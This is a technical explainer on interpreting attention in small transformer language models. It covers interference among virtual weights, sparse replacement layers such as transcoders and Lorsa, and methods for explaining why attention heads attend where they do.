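Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and $p$ is the model's probability for each of those tokens. The formula takes the variance of $a$ under those probabilities and averages it over about 537 million tokens of text. The result approximates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score of one token $j$, it simplifies to

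$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the strength of the weight's source.

Suppose a weight adds 2 to a token's score. If the model gives that token a probability of 20%, the weight's contribution to effectiveness in that context is ½ × 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the probability is 0.01%, the contribution is about 0.0002. A large weight therefore has little effect if it promotes a token that the rest of the model has made very unlikely.

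Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when one removes the weight. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, in units called nats. For a weight leading directly to token $j$, the loss in one context changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \ln\!\left(1 - p_j\left(1 - e^{-sw}\right)\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

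In the example where the token has a probability of 20%, removing the weight cuts it to about 3%. The loss rises by 1.81 if the token is correct and falls by 0.19 if it is not. The weight therefore helps on average if the token is correct in more than about 9.5% of such cases. Most weights help in some contexts and hurt in others, so the researchers needed up to a billion tokens of text to estimate the average effect of one weight.

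### The connection from "IN" to "utions"

The clearest example of an interference weight involves capitalised words in the titles of academic papers, such as "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter. After "IN", the model correctly predicts the final "E". However, the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to a prediction promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it therefore makes the prediction worse.

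The weight does little damage because other paths make "utions" very unlikely. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, with other plausible upper-case endings below them. This example is especially good evidence of interference because the path from "IN" to "utions" bypasses the MLP, so errors in the transcoder's features can't have caused the weight.

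Some of the largest weights are nevertheless useful. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text promote the first bytes of Chinese characters, which helps the model's predictions. But the largest weights from a feature for the ends of French and other European words promote tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down, but leaves other harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top.

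### Position signals that cancel

Large weights can also mislead when their effects cancel. For example, one MLP feature responds to line breaks in repeated declarations in code. Its largest positive input weights come from token positions, which suggests that it responds to where a token is in the text. The line-break token has only a weak positive weight, and other whitespace tokens have strongly negative ones.

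The position signal reaches the feature both directly and through attention. The researchers compared the two contributions at every position in 271 passages and found that one fell by about 0.99 whenever the other rose by 1. Their sum is nearly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active. Someone who looked at only the direct weights or only the attention weights would wrongly conclude that position matters a great deal.

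The feature depends on attention to earlier tokens such as "public" and ");", which indicate that the text is code. Line breaks and other whitespace tokens attend to similar earlier tokens and receive similar amounts of input from them. But the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights, so the feature needs more input to respond strongly to them, and it does so only at line breaks. When the weights were ranked by effectiveness, those of the line break and the other whitespace tokens came out at the top.

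An early attention head may likewise write something that cancels part of the token or position signal already in the residual stream, and the head's weights alone won't show this. The researchers' scores may not show it either, because each score covers only one weight. Removing one of two cancelling weights can change the model's predictions even if removing both would not.

### How many weights the model can do without

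The researchers removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and tested the remaining ones on new text. Removing 45% had almost no effect on the loss. Removing 70% raised it by about 0.01 nats, so the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats, which is still small because the trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of random guessing. But removing 99%, which left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made predictions much worse.

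Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every stage. The researchers also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen from all six families, and found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Effectiveness separated them better. The most effective weights were all helpful and the least effective had almost no influence, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in between. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

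In a second, random sample of 7,765 weights, average helpfulness was positive for 47.6%, zero for about 13%, and negative for the remaining 40% or so, although many of the averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. Harmful weights were nearly as common as helpful ones, but their total harm was only about 8% of the helpful weights' total benefit. Interference in this model is therefore a bigger problem for people who read the weights than for the model's predictions.

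### The query–key weights

The query–key weights are the most relevant to where heads attend. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that they were generally less effective and less helpful than weights leading directly to predictions, but size, effectiveness and helpfulness were related in the same way in both groups. Removing the least effective query–key weights again did less damage than removing the smallest ones.

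Query–key weights score lower partly because there are about six times as many of them as there are weights from features to predictions. Each would therefore contribute less even if the two families were equally important overall. A query–key weight also affects predictions less directly, by shifting the attention pattern.

Suppose a query–key weight adds 1 to the score of an earlier token. If that token receives half of the head's attention, removing the weight reduces its share from 0.5 to about 0.27. If it receives only 1% of the attention, removing the weight reduces its share to about 0.4%, a much smaller change. The head's output then shifts in proportion to

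$$v_k - \bar{v}$$

where $v_k$ is what the head would write if it attended only to that token, and $\bar{v}$ is what it writes now. If all the tokens it attends to would make it write the same thing, moving attention between them has no effect.

A query–key weight may have low effectiveness because it results from interference, its two tokens rarely occur together, or the head spreads its attention over many tokens. The last possibility is important for early layers. The six broad heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small average over about 50 tokens, so most of their individual query–key weights probably have little effect, even though the average is useful to the next MLP. If researchers could remove many query–key weights from an early layer without harm, that result would be consistent with both interference and useful averaging over many tokens.

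The scores for query–key weights are also less exact than those for weights leading directly to predictions. The calculation treats repeated uses of a weight in one passage as independent, leaves out some relations between features, and assumes that changing the attention pattern does not switch any feature on or off.

### Why so many useful weights remain

The hope behind this research is that removing the interference will leave a readable model, but the one-layer model would still be far too dense to read. Nearly half of its 331 million virtual weights may help at least slightly. Keeping 90% of the estimated total benefit would take about 8 million weights (2.4%), nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and keeping 99% would take about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of single weights, so they could be wrong when one removes many weights at once.

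The researchers doubt that a better way to rank the weights would help much, and suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. Suppose a model has learned that a token ending one word makes a token starting a new word more likely. If there are 1,000 tokens of each type, this rule becomes a million separate weights between tokens. All of them may be helpful, but nobody could find the rule by reading them one by one. A description that grouped tokens by role could express the rule with a single weight.

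The units may also be wrong because some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and the researchers think the four heads probably do too. Parameter decomposition finds its units in the weights instead, but the researchers expect similar interference between them. Whether superposition causes such mixed units is disputed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, argues that superposition was not why neurons in early models seemed to have several meanings, though his argument is about neurons, not attention weights.

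### Interference at different depths

The results partly support the explanation that interference hides useful connections in early attention. Many connections can be removed with little harm to the model's predictions, and those that remain are sometimes easier to read. But a one-layer model can't show whether interference is worse in early layers than in late ones, because its only attention layer reads the original tokens, like an early layer, and writes directly to the predictions, like a late one.

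The calculation with random directions suggests that noise in attention scores may increase with depth. If the token and its position each count as one feature in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, $n = 2$ and $d = 768$, and the noise is below 0.003. Later layers have more features at each position, so their heads should pick up more accidental matches. However, a token's vector may already combine features for its spelling, meaning and part of speech, in which case layer 0 would have more interference than estimated here.

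## Sparse replacements for attention layers

Tokens and whole heads may be the wrong units for interpreting an attention layer. Several groups have therefore trained replacements that imitate a layer, or only its output, using thousands of simple parts, with only a few active at each token. If early attention is inherently messier than late attention, replacements for early layers should need more active parts, make larger errors or be harder to describe.

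| Method | Input | Training target | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | Outputs of a layer's heads at one position | The same outputs | None |
| Attention-value autoencoder | Value vectors of many heads at one position | The same value vectors | None |
| Multitoken transcoder | Residual stream at every position | The attention layer's output, or the stream after the whole layer | Mixtures of the original heads' patterns |
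| Attention replacement layer | Residual stream at every position | The attention layer's output | Newly learned |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | Residual stream at every position | The attention layer's output | Newly learned, shared by groups of units |

### Features of an attention layer's output

Attention-output autoencoders explain what a layer writes at a position but not why it attends where it does. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* used them for its survey of GPT-2 small. Most of the autoencoders had 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers. If one holds the attention patterns fixed, this vector is a sum of contributions from each head and each earlier token, so one can trace a feature's strength to particular heads and tokens.

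Every model the team studied had features that continue a repeated phrase, features for local context such as "this sentence is a question", and features for the general topic. One feature from a two-layer model promotes "board" when "board" followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a million tokens, the team found 68 places where this pattern occurred but the feature stayed inactive, and "board" was clearly the wrong prediction there. One induction head produces almost all of this feature.

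Another feature in the same layer is active in questions that begin with "Which", and several heads contribute to it. Together, these heads mostly copy information from the word "Which". This copying accounts for over 95% of the variation in the feature's strength, excluding weak activations. The relation is easy to state, but studying a single head would reveal only part of it.

### A test on sentences with names

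Readable features are of little use if they leave out information the model uses, so the team tested each autoencoder by replacing the layer's output with the autoencoder's approximation. They used ordinary text and sentences such as "When John and Mary left, John gave the keys to", where the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". In the table, a loss recovered of 100% means that the model predicts as well as it did before the replacement, and 0% means that it predicts no better than with the layer's output set to zero.

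| Layers | Active features per token (L0) | Loss recovered on ordinary text | Preference for the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | Falls noticeably |
| 1–6 | 15–20 | 78–90% | Nearly unchanged |
| 7–8 | 19–20 | 76–83% | Falls noticeably |
| 9–11 | 8–21 | 83–89% | Rises, but the overall predictions are distorted |

The replacements are not consistently worse in early layers. The layer 0 replacement needs the fewest features and scores best on ordinary text, but it fails on the name task. The layer 1 replacement recovers only 78% of the loss, the second-lowest figure after layer 8's 76%, but it is accurate enough for the name task.

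The team suggests the late layers fail because they contain many features for particular names, each too rare for the autoencoder to learn. They also suspect the late dictionaries miss heads that suppress copying, such as head 10.7, which would explain why the preference for the right name rises.

Neither suggestion explains layer 0. Its 99% score may overstate how good the approximation is. The score compares the approximation with removing the layer's output altogether, so if removal does great damage, the missing 1% could still matter. Ordinary text also rarely depends on whether a particular name has occurred before, so failing to detect repeated names may barely lower the score. One head in layer 0 detects repeated tokens, which is useful for the name task, but an average of three active features may be too few to record this reliably.

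Where the approximation is good, features can reveal information that attention patterns don't show. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 5 and 6 pass on information about the position of the repeated name, but not what that information was. Three features in layer 5 suggested that it is whether the name first appeared before or after "and". The team confirmed this without the autoencoder. They replaced the two layers' outputs at the repeated name with outputs from sentences that had other names and different spacing but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

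### Features that choose their own mixture of heads

An output feature describes what has arrived at a token, but it has no fixed connection to the tokens or heads it came from. The multitoken transcoder of Jermyn and colleagues adds this connection. Each feature reads the residual stream at an earlier position, moves its activation to later positions and writes along one direction there. To move it, the transcoder uses a weighted sum of the original heads' attention patterns:

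$$\text{output}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h m_{kh}\, A^{(h)}_{ij}\Big)\, a_k(x_j)$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction along which feature $k$ writes, $a_k(x_j)$ is its activation at position $j$, $A^{(h)}$ is the attention pattern of head $h$, and $m_{kh}$ is the weight of head $h$ in feature $k$. Training penalises the error in the output, and it also penalises the total activation so that few features are active at once.

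Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many of the features had clean attention patterns. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Features that continued repeated phrases relied mainly on known induction heads, and many of these features used nearly the same mixture of heads. Other groups of features with similar mixtures seemed to track the position in a clause or to predict punctuation that separates items.

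The weights $m_{kh}$ can be negative, so a feature can attend negatively to a token. No single head can do this, because softmax never produces a negative weight. For example, if two heads give two tokens weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), subtracting the second pattern from the first gives (0.4, −0.4). Many of the trained features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues aren't sure what this is for, but they compare it to edge detection in images.

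To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. They did not report the comparison layer by layer, so it can't show whether early layers depend on several heads more than late layers do.

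In another experiment they trained an ordinary autoencoder and a single-head transcoder together, alternating between the two, but let only the autoencoder's training determine when each feature was active. Many of the resulting features attended broadly or had several unrelated meanings, and they were substantially harder to interpret than the features of either earlier transcoder. Since the heads were the same in both cases, some of the apparent diffuseness of attention can come from separately describing what a head moves and where it moves it.

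### What the single-head comparison can show

Redundancy could explain much of the increase in L0, the number of active features, when each feature is tied to a single head. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, one of which usually needs a longer match than the other. If both find the same earlier phrase and promote the same next word, a transcoder whose features can use several heads needs one active feature to describe this, while one with single-head features needs two. L0 doubles, even though each head does the whole job and a person could understand either one alone. Three or four similar heads would triple or quadruple L0, which would cover the rest of the reported range.

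This is one behaviour distributed across heads, not attention superposition, and it wouldn't make early heads hard to interpret. For example, heads 4 and 7 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small overlap in this way, but each can be interpreted by itself.

The poor quality of the single-head features is better evidence of mixing, because redundancy alone doesn't explain why these features attend between unrelated tokens. If a head's pattern combines several jobs, subtracting the pattern of another head that shares one of those jobs could isolate the rest. But the quality judgement came from inspecting examples, and a dictionary that must use few features may also merge unrelated cases.

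### Content that two layers share

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features shared between layers. An attention-value autoencoder joins the value vectors of many heads at one position into a single vector and approximates it. They trained one autoencoder on layer 4, another on layer 10 and a third on both layers together. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

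That is close to the most one could expect from sharing. If two separate autoencoders use 30 features each, a joint one can describe everything with 30 when both layers read exactly the same content, but it still needs about 60 when they read entirely different content.

Jermyn and colleagues take this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers, but it does not show that layers 4 and 10 carry out one attention behaviour together. Heads in the two layers may read the same fact about a token from the residual stream and use it for different purposes. Their value vectors contain no information about where the heads attend. The two layers also had the model's clearest induction heads, so they are more likely than most pairs to read similar information.

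If behaviours do extend across layers, someone who studies only an early layer will find fragments of them, even when no two heads in that layer share a job. Fragments would also appear in the later layer, so this would not by itself make early layers harder to interpret. Studying layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model also leaves the lowest layers untested.

### A replacement layer that was hard to train

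All the methods so far either ignore attention patterns or borrow them from the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried something more ambitious, an attention layer with many more heads that learns its own patterns. To keep the heads simple, they designed a penalty for each one:

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

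The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $W$, so it grows with both the magnitude of the matrix and the number of directions it acts on.

A calculation shows why $\beta$ must lie in this range. Let every direction have singular value 1 and take $\beta = 0.75$. Two unrelated skip-trigrams in one head need two directions in each circuit, which gives a penalty of $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 2.8$. Putting them in separate heads lowers the total penalty to 2, or 1 per head. An induction head that matches tokens along four directions and copies information along four others has a penalty of $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$. Splitting it into heads with one direction in each circuit would take 16 heads and raise the total penalty to 16, so minimizing the penalty keeps the induction head whole.

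Training worked less well than the theory. Some of the learned heads handled particular skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think this was most likely because they had not optimised the training well. They found it hard to run many heads efficiently and had no clear measure for comparing versions. The messy results are therefore weak evidence about attention itself.

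### Lorsa

Lorsa, from He and colleagues, makes a similar idea easier to train by fixing the simplicity of each unit in advance. A Lorsa unit is an attention head that reads along one direction $w_v$ and writes along one direction $w_o$. Its activation at position $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

and its output is $z_i w_o$. At each position the layer keeps only the units with the largest activations, and training minimises the difference between their summed output and that of the original layer. For each layer of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced 12 heads with about 6,000 units, 64 of them active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B they replaced 32 heads with about 32,000 units, 128 of them active.

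In Pythia, each group of 64 Lorsa units shares its query and key weights, so a layer has only 96 different attention patterns. Lorsa's performance also fell sharply when He and colleagues gave its query and key vectors fewer dimensions than the original heads had. Lorsa therefore simplifies what a unit copies much more than where it attends.

Some units are more specialized versions of known attention heads. One continues repeated phrases only when the next word is "you", and it draws almost equally on two induction heads. In Llama, other units keep attending from later tokens in a sentence to words about one topic, such as the presidency. Given "36+62=", three units together identify the first number, because 36 is the only number all three respond to. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8.

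In an appendix, He and colleagues report an ablation that bears on attention superposition, although they ran it for a different reason. They fixed Lorsa's query and key weights to those of the original heads, so that each unit had to use an existing head's attention pattern. The share of the output's variance that Lorsa failed to explain rose only from about 11.3% to 12.4%. It would probably have risen more if most attention behaviours needed a pattern that no single head has. This doesn't contradict the transcoder result, since a replacement can reach a similar error by splitting one distributed behaviour among several units.

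### Lorsa at different depths

He et al. come closest to testing whether early layers share heads more than late ones. For each unit in Pythia, they estimated how much of its output came from each original head, then counted the heads needed to account for 90%. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. (In the main text, they report that about 25% of the units are spread over several heads, which agrees with these figures from the appendix only if "several" means at least three.) They found no clear trend across layers.

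This counts against the idea that early attention is hard to interpret because early layers spread each relation over more heads. If they did, units in early layers would draw on more heads than units in later layers, but Lorsa finds no such trend, at least in a small model. However, the count can't distinguish useful cooperation from redundancy. A unit that draws on two nearly identical heads counts the same as one that needs both of its heads, and the proportion of each might change with depth.

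Interpretability scores for both Lorsa units and autoencoder features fell with depth. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight passages in which a unit was most active and asked it to describe the unit, then to use the description to predict the unit's activity in four more such passages and four random ones. They tested 100 units per layer and ran a similar test on which earlier tokens contributed to a unit's activation. In 24 comparisons with autoencoder features, Lorsa scored significantly better in 6 and worse in 3. Units score higher on this test if they follow rules that one can recognise from a few strong examples, as many early units probably do.

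Even so, none of the 20 interpretable Pythia units that He and colleagues chose for their table are from layers 0 to 3, and neither are their four examples of previously known heads. This gap fits the fifth candidate explanation, that early units follow consistent rules that nobody has thought worth naming. It may also have arisen because known heads, most of which are in later layers, guided the search. He and colleagues later added a type of unit that performs induction on characters instead of tokens, a simple rule that someone looking only for relations between whole tokens could miss.

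The errors of Lorsa and of autoencoders trained on the same layers rise and fall together across depth, and are also correlated on individual tokens. He et al. suspect that both methods miss the same things, perhaps very rare features or parts of the output that don't split into a few directions. If so, agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Unused features in early layers

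Many of the parts in these dictionaries never become active. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, linked this to the geometry of what attention layers write. They measured how many dimensions the outputs effectively use:

$$\text{effective dimensions} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

Here the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of a large table of outputs. The formula returns the full number of dimensions if all of them are equal, and a number close to 1 if one is much larger than the rest. Attention outputs effectively used about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

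Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and counted the features that stayed inactive for 10 million tokens.

| Layer (of 32) | Effective dimensions (of 4,096) | Unused at L0 = 32 | Unused at L0 = 64 | Unused at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |

Layer 7, the earliest of the three layers, does worst by this measure. At an L0 of 64, its dictionary has about 8,000 working features, while the other two have more than 14,000 each. A smaller working dictionary may have to merge relations that a larger one would separate, so a researcher could mistake a limit of the tool for a property of early attention. But layer 7 is more than a fifth of the way up the model, so these figures are weak evidence about the first few layers.

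Many autoencoder features go unused largely because training usually starts with random feature directions, many of which the layer hardly writes to. Wang and colleagues instead started the features in the directions that the layer's outputs use most. In layer 15, with an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of unused features from about 16,000 to 4 and slightly lowered the error. A similar change sharply reduced the number of unused Lorsa units.

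The cause of unused features is still uncertain. Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation between low effective dimension and unused features but did not establish how one leads to the other. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a different account, in which activations have a large constant offset and features that point away from it are inactive from the start. Its measure of activation outliers predicted the initial share of unused features well across 454 combinations of model and layer. Under either account, a dictionary's quality could vary with depth for reasons unrelated to how understandable the layer is.

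Wang and colleagues also suggest that attention outputs use few dimensions because heads in superposition write to overlapping spaces. The heads of Llama-3.1-8B could together write along 4,096 separate directions, but their outputs use fewer, so some overlap is likely. However, outputs can also overlap without attention superposition, because two heads can write the same feature while doing separate jobs. For example, a grammar head and a topic head might both promote "were".

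### Why cleaner parts don't prove that heads were mixed

A replacement with thousands of parts will often look easier to interpret than a dozen heads, even if no job is shared between heads. For example, an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku links years, word pieces and line breaks. A good replacement should give each of these jobs its own units, and each unit would be easier to describe than the head. This would confirm that the head is polysemantic, but not that it shares any of its jobs with other heads.

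Training also favors sparse, separable parts, whether or not the original model computes with them. The replacement only has to produce the right output, and it may compute that output differently from the model, as the gated attention block could in the toy models. To show that a learned unit corresponds to something in the model, researchers need to change the corresponding part of the original computation and predict the result, as they did for layers 5 and 6 in the experiment with "and" and "alongside". Nobody has reported such tests for a broad sample of units in the first few layers.

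These methods also don't explain why attention goes where it does. A transcoder reuses the original model's attention patterns, and Lorsa's shared query and key weights are about as complex as those of an ordinary head. Jermyn and colleagues found that adding attention-output features to maps of a model's computation helped only moderately, because one could often guess the features from a map without them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the widely used Circuit Tracer replaces a model's MLPs but keeps its original attention. Jermyn and colleagues note that for multiple-choice questions, all the interesting logic is in choosing which answer to attend to. They have begun to study that choice with a separate method called query–key diagonalisation.

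## Explaining why a head attends where it does

An attention score depends on two vectors, the query at one token and the key at another, so explaining it means explaining a pair. Suppose the query token has features with strengths $f_a$ and the key token has features with strengths $g_c$. The score is then a sum over all combinations:

$$s = \sum_a \sum_c f_a\, g_c\, M_{ac}, \qquad M_{ac} = \frac{w_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, w_c}{\sqrt{d}}$$

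Here $M_{ac}$ is the virtual weight between features $a$ and $c$ in one head. If 20 features are active at each token, a single score has 400 terms. A dictionary of 2,400 features on each side allows 5.76 million pairs per head, or 69 million in a layer of twelve heads.

Softmax adds another difficulty because it makes most variation in low scores irrelevant to the attention pattern. Scores of (6, 0, −2) give weights of about (0.997, 0.002, 0.0003). Swapping the two low scores barely changes the pattern, but a dictionary trained to reproduce queries and keys exactly would still use features to record the difference between them. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Wynrow and Sharkey, 2024) calls this attention-irrelevant variance. Some of it probably comes from information that the residual stream carries for other layers.

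Ignoring low scores is less helpful for explaining heads that attend broadly. If a head's attention weights are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, swapping the lower two moves about 6% of the attention. If many early heads attend broadly, more of the variation in their scores matters.

### A dictionary trained on attention patterns

Wynrow and Sharkey trained two sparse networks for each of layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. One computes the queries of all twelve heads from the residual stream, and the other computes the keys. They trained the networks mainly to reproduce the original attention pattern, so errors in irrelevant scores added little to the loss. Each network had 2,400 features. In an earlier, less careful trial that reproduced the queries and keys themselves, they needed about 16,000 features to get patterns of similar quality.

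Wynrow and Sharkey then had to find which query features matter to which key features. The largest virtual weights are an unreliable guide to this too, partly because a model could save space by giving similar directions to features that never occur together. The researchers gave the weight for each of the 69 million pairs an adjustable multiplier and trained the multipliers towards zero wherever this preserved the attention pattern. Only 25,000 to 51,000 pairs remained, less than 0.1%.

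The reconstructed patterns looked accurate, with an L0 of 14 to 20 for each network. Using them in the model recovered almost all of the performance lost when the patterns are removed. That test is fairly lenient, because removing the patterns does less damage than removing other components.

Between 80% and 95% of the features died during training, meaning they stopped activating. The last column below shows the product of the two counts of live features.

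| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Possible live pairs per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | about 75,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | about 40,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | about 126,000 |

Live pairs make up only 1–2% of all possible pairs, so most of the reduction to under 0.1% came from dead features. Wynrow and Sharkey estimate that the multipliers removed 80–90% of the live pairs. They suspect that attention does use few features, since the number of live features stayed similar when they changed the dictionary size or the learning rate. But they also think their training was poor, and they did not use the standard technique for reviving dead features.

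Layer 2 has 668 live features in total, more than layer 6 (413) and fewer than layer 10 (736), so there is no sign in these counts that early attention depends on an unusually large number of features.

The live features were active much more often than autoencoder features for the same layers, which is surprising if they overlap. The strongest partners of one very common query feature included a key feature that is active only on the start-of-text marker, which suggests that the query feature directs heads to the attention sink. That would explain why it is so common, since heads often need to do nothing.

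All the feature pairs that Wynrow and Sharkey describe by name come from layer 10. In head 10.0, which copies names, and head 10.7, which suppresses copying, the most active pair included a key feature for names. Other query features, including one for titles that come before a name, also attended to that key feature. Moving names may therefore be several tasks with different triggers, which could explain why the model has so many similar name-mover heads. Another pair linked months to numbers that might be the day of the month, and a third linked prompts such as "Subscribe to" with earlier words about the subject.

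How Wynrow and Sharkey chose their examples is enough to explain why they all come from layer 10. They looked for names in that layer because earlier research had already found the relevant heads there. They drew the other two examples from random samples, and even if the three layers were equally readable, both would come from layer 10 about one time in nine. They also found many features and pairs "extremely opaque", but didn't say whether these were more common in layer 2.

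### Giving each feature one partner

Query–key diagonalisation, which Jermyn and colleagues developed at Anthropic, avoids the long list of pairs by allowing each query feature to interact with only one key feature:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_k a_k(q_i)\, b_k(k_j)$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the activations of the two partners. Each feature has only one partner, so $n$ features on each side give $n$ pairs instead of $n^2$. In the rank-one version, each activation is a single number. Jermyn and colleagues trained these features to reproduce a head's attention pattern after softmax, with penalties to keep few of them active.

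Rank-one features did not reproduce the patterns well. Jermyn and colleagues had difficulty reducing the normalised error to about 0.25 while keeping L0 well below the number of dimensions in the head. The limit on L0 matters because a score is already a sum of $d$ products, one for each dimension of the query and key, so a description with $d$ active pairs would be no simpler than the head.

In almost every version Jermyn and colleagues tried, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all the effect on attention scores, however many features were available. When they trained on one head, the other features were usually dead or almost never active. When they trained on all the heads in a layer together, the other features often cancelled out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them. They suspect that a reasonable number of rank-one features can't describe how attention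 patterns form, and have turned to features with several dimensions. They do not break the results down by layer, so the results can't show whether early attention is harder to describe.

The induction features were usually easy to interpret. Some matched surnames, others syllables that start with C or K, and others words for directions. Induction may suit this method because each query feature has a natural partner, as "Mary" does in "the token after Mary". A general preference for names fits the method less well because many query features can trigger it.

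The bilinear dictionary seems to have succeeded where diagonalisation failed, but it may not describe a single attention score much more briefly than the head itself does. Its L0 counts active features, while a score depends on pairs of them. With 14 to 20 active features on each side, there are 196 to 400 possible pairs. If the multipliers remove 80–90% of these, roughly 20 to 80 remain, compared with the 64 dimensions of a head in GPT-2 small. This estimate is rough because features that often occur together are more likely to keep their connection.

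Franco and colleagues needed only one to four singular vectors, but their task was easier. They were explaining attention to one token, while diagonalisation has to reproduce the whole attention pattern on any text.

### Explaining one score at a time

A less ambitious approach is to explain a single score in a single text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this method QK attribution. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at the query position $i$ and the key position $j$ as

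$$x_i = \sum_a f_a w_a + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c g_c w_c + b + e_j$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, called the bias, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the parts that the autoencoder fails to capture. Writing $W$ for $W_Q^{\top} W_K / \sqrt{d}$ and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} f_a g_c\, w_a^{\top} W w_c + \sum_a f_a\, w_a^{\top} W b + \sum_c g_c\, b^{\top} W w_c + b^{\top} W b + \text{error terms}$$

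Kamath and colleagues list these terms by size. The double sum contains the matches between features. The terms $f_a\, w_a^{\top} W b$ and $b^{\top} W b$ are the same for every key token, so softmax cancels them. The terms $g_c\, b^{\top} W w_c$ make a head attend more to certain key tokens regardless of the query, as some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do with names.

A simple example is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier method that held the attention patterns fixed could show that the model copied the name from the first sentence, but not why the heads attended there.

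QK attributions show that attention from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" forms in two steps. First, heads in an earlier layer attend from "Sally" back to the "Aunt" before it, because a query feature for first names matches a key feature for titles that come before names. These heads write at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Later heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", both because "Sally" is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

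To test this account, Kamath and colleagues reduced the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where it entered the QK circuits of the relevant heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. They had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes, probably because those heads otherwise compensate. The behaviour is therefore spread across many heads, even though it is easy to describe.

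An attention score can also have several independent causes. When a text calls an aunt "Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". The heads that copy "Sue" match features roughly as follows.

| Query feature at the second "Mary" | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Strong | Weak |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Weak | Strong |

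A single pair of directions cannot produce this table, because a rank-one match that is strong in both diagonal cells must also be strong in at least one of the other two. Kamath and colleagues found more matches in the same heads and call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they clash. The researchers had guessed that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

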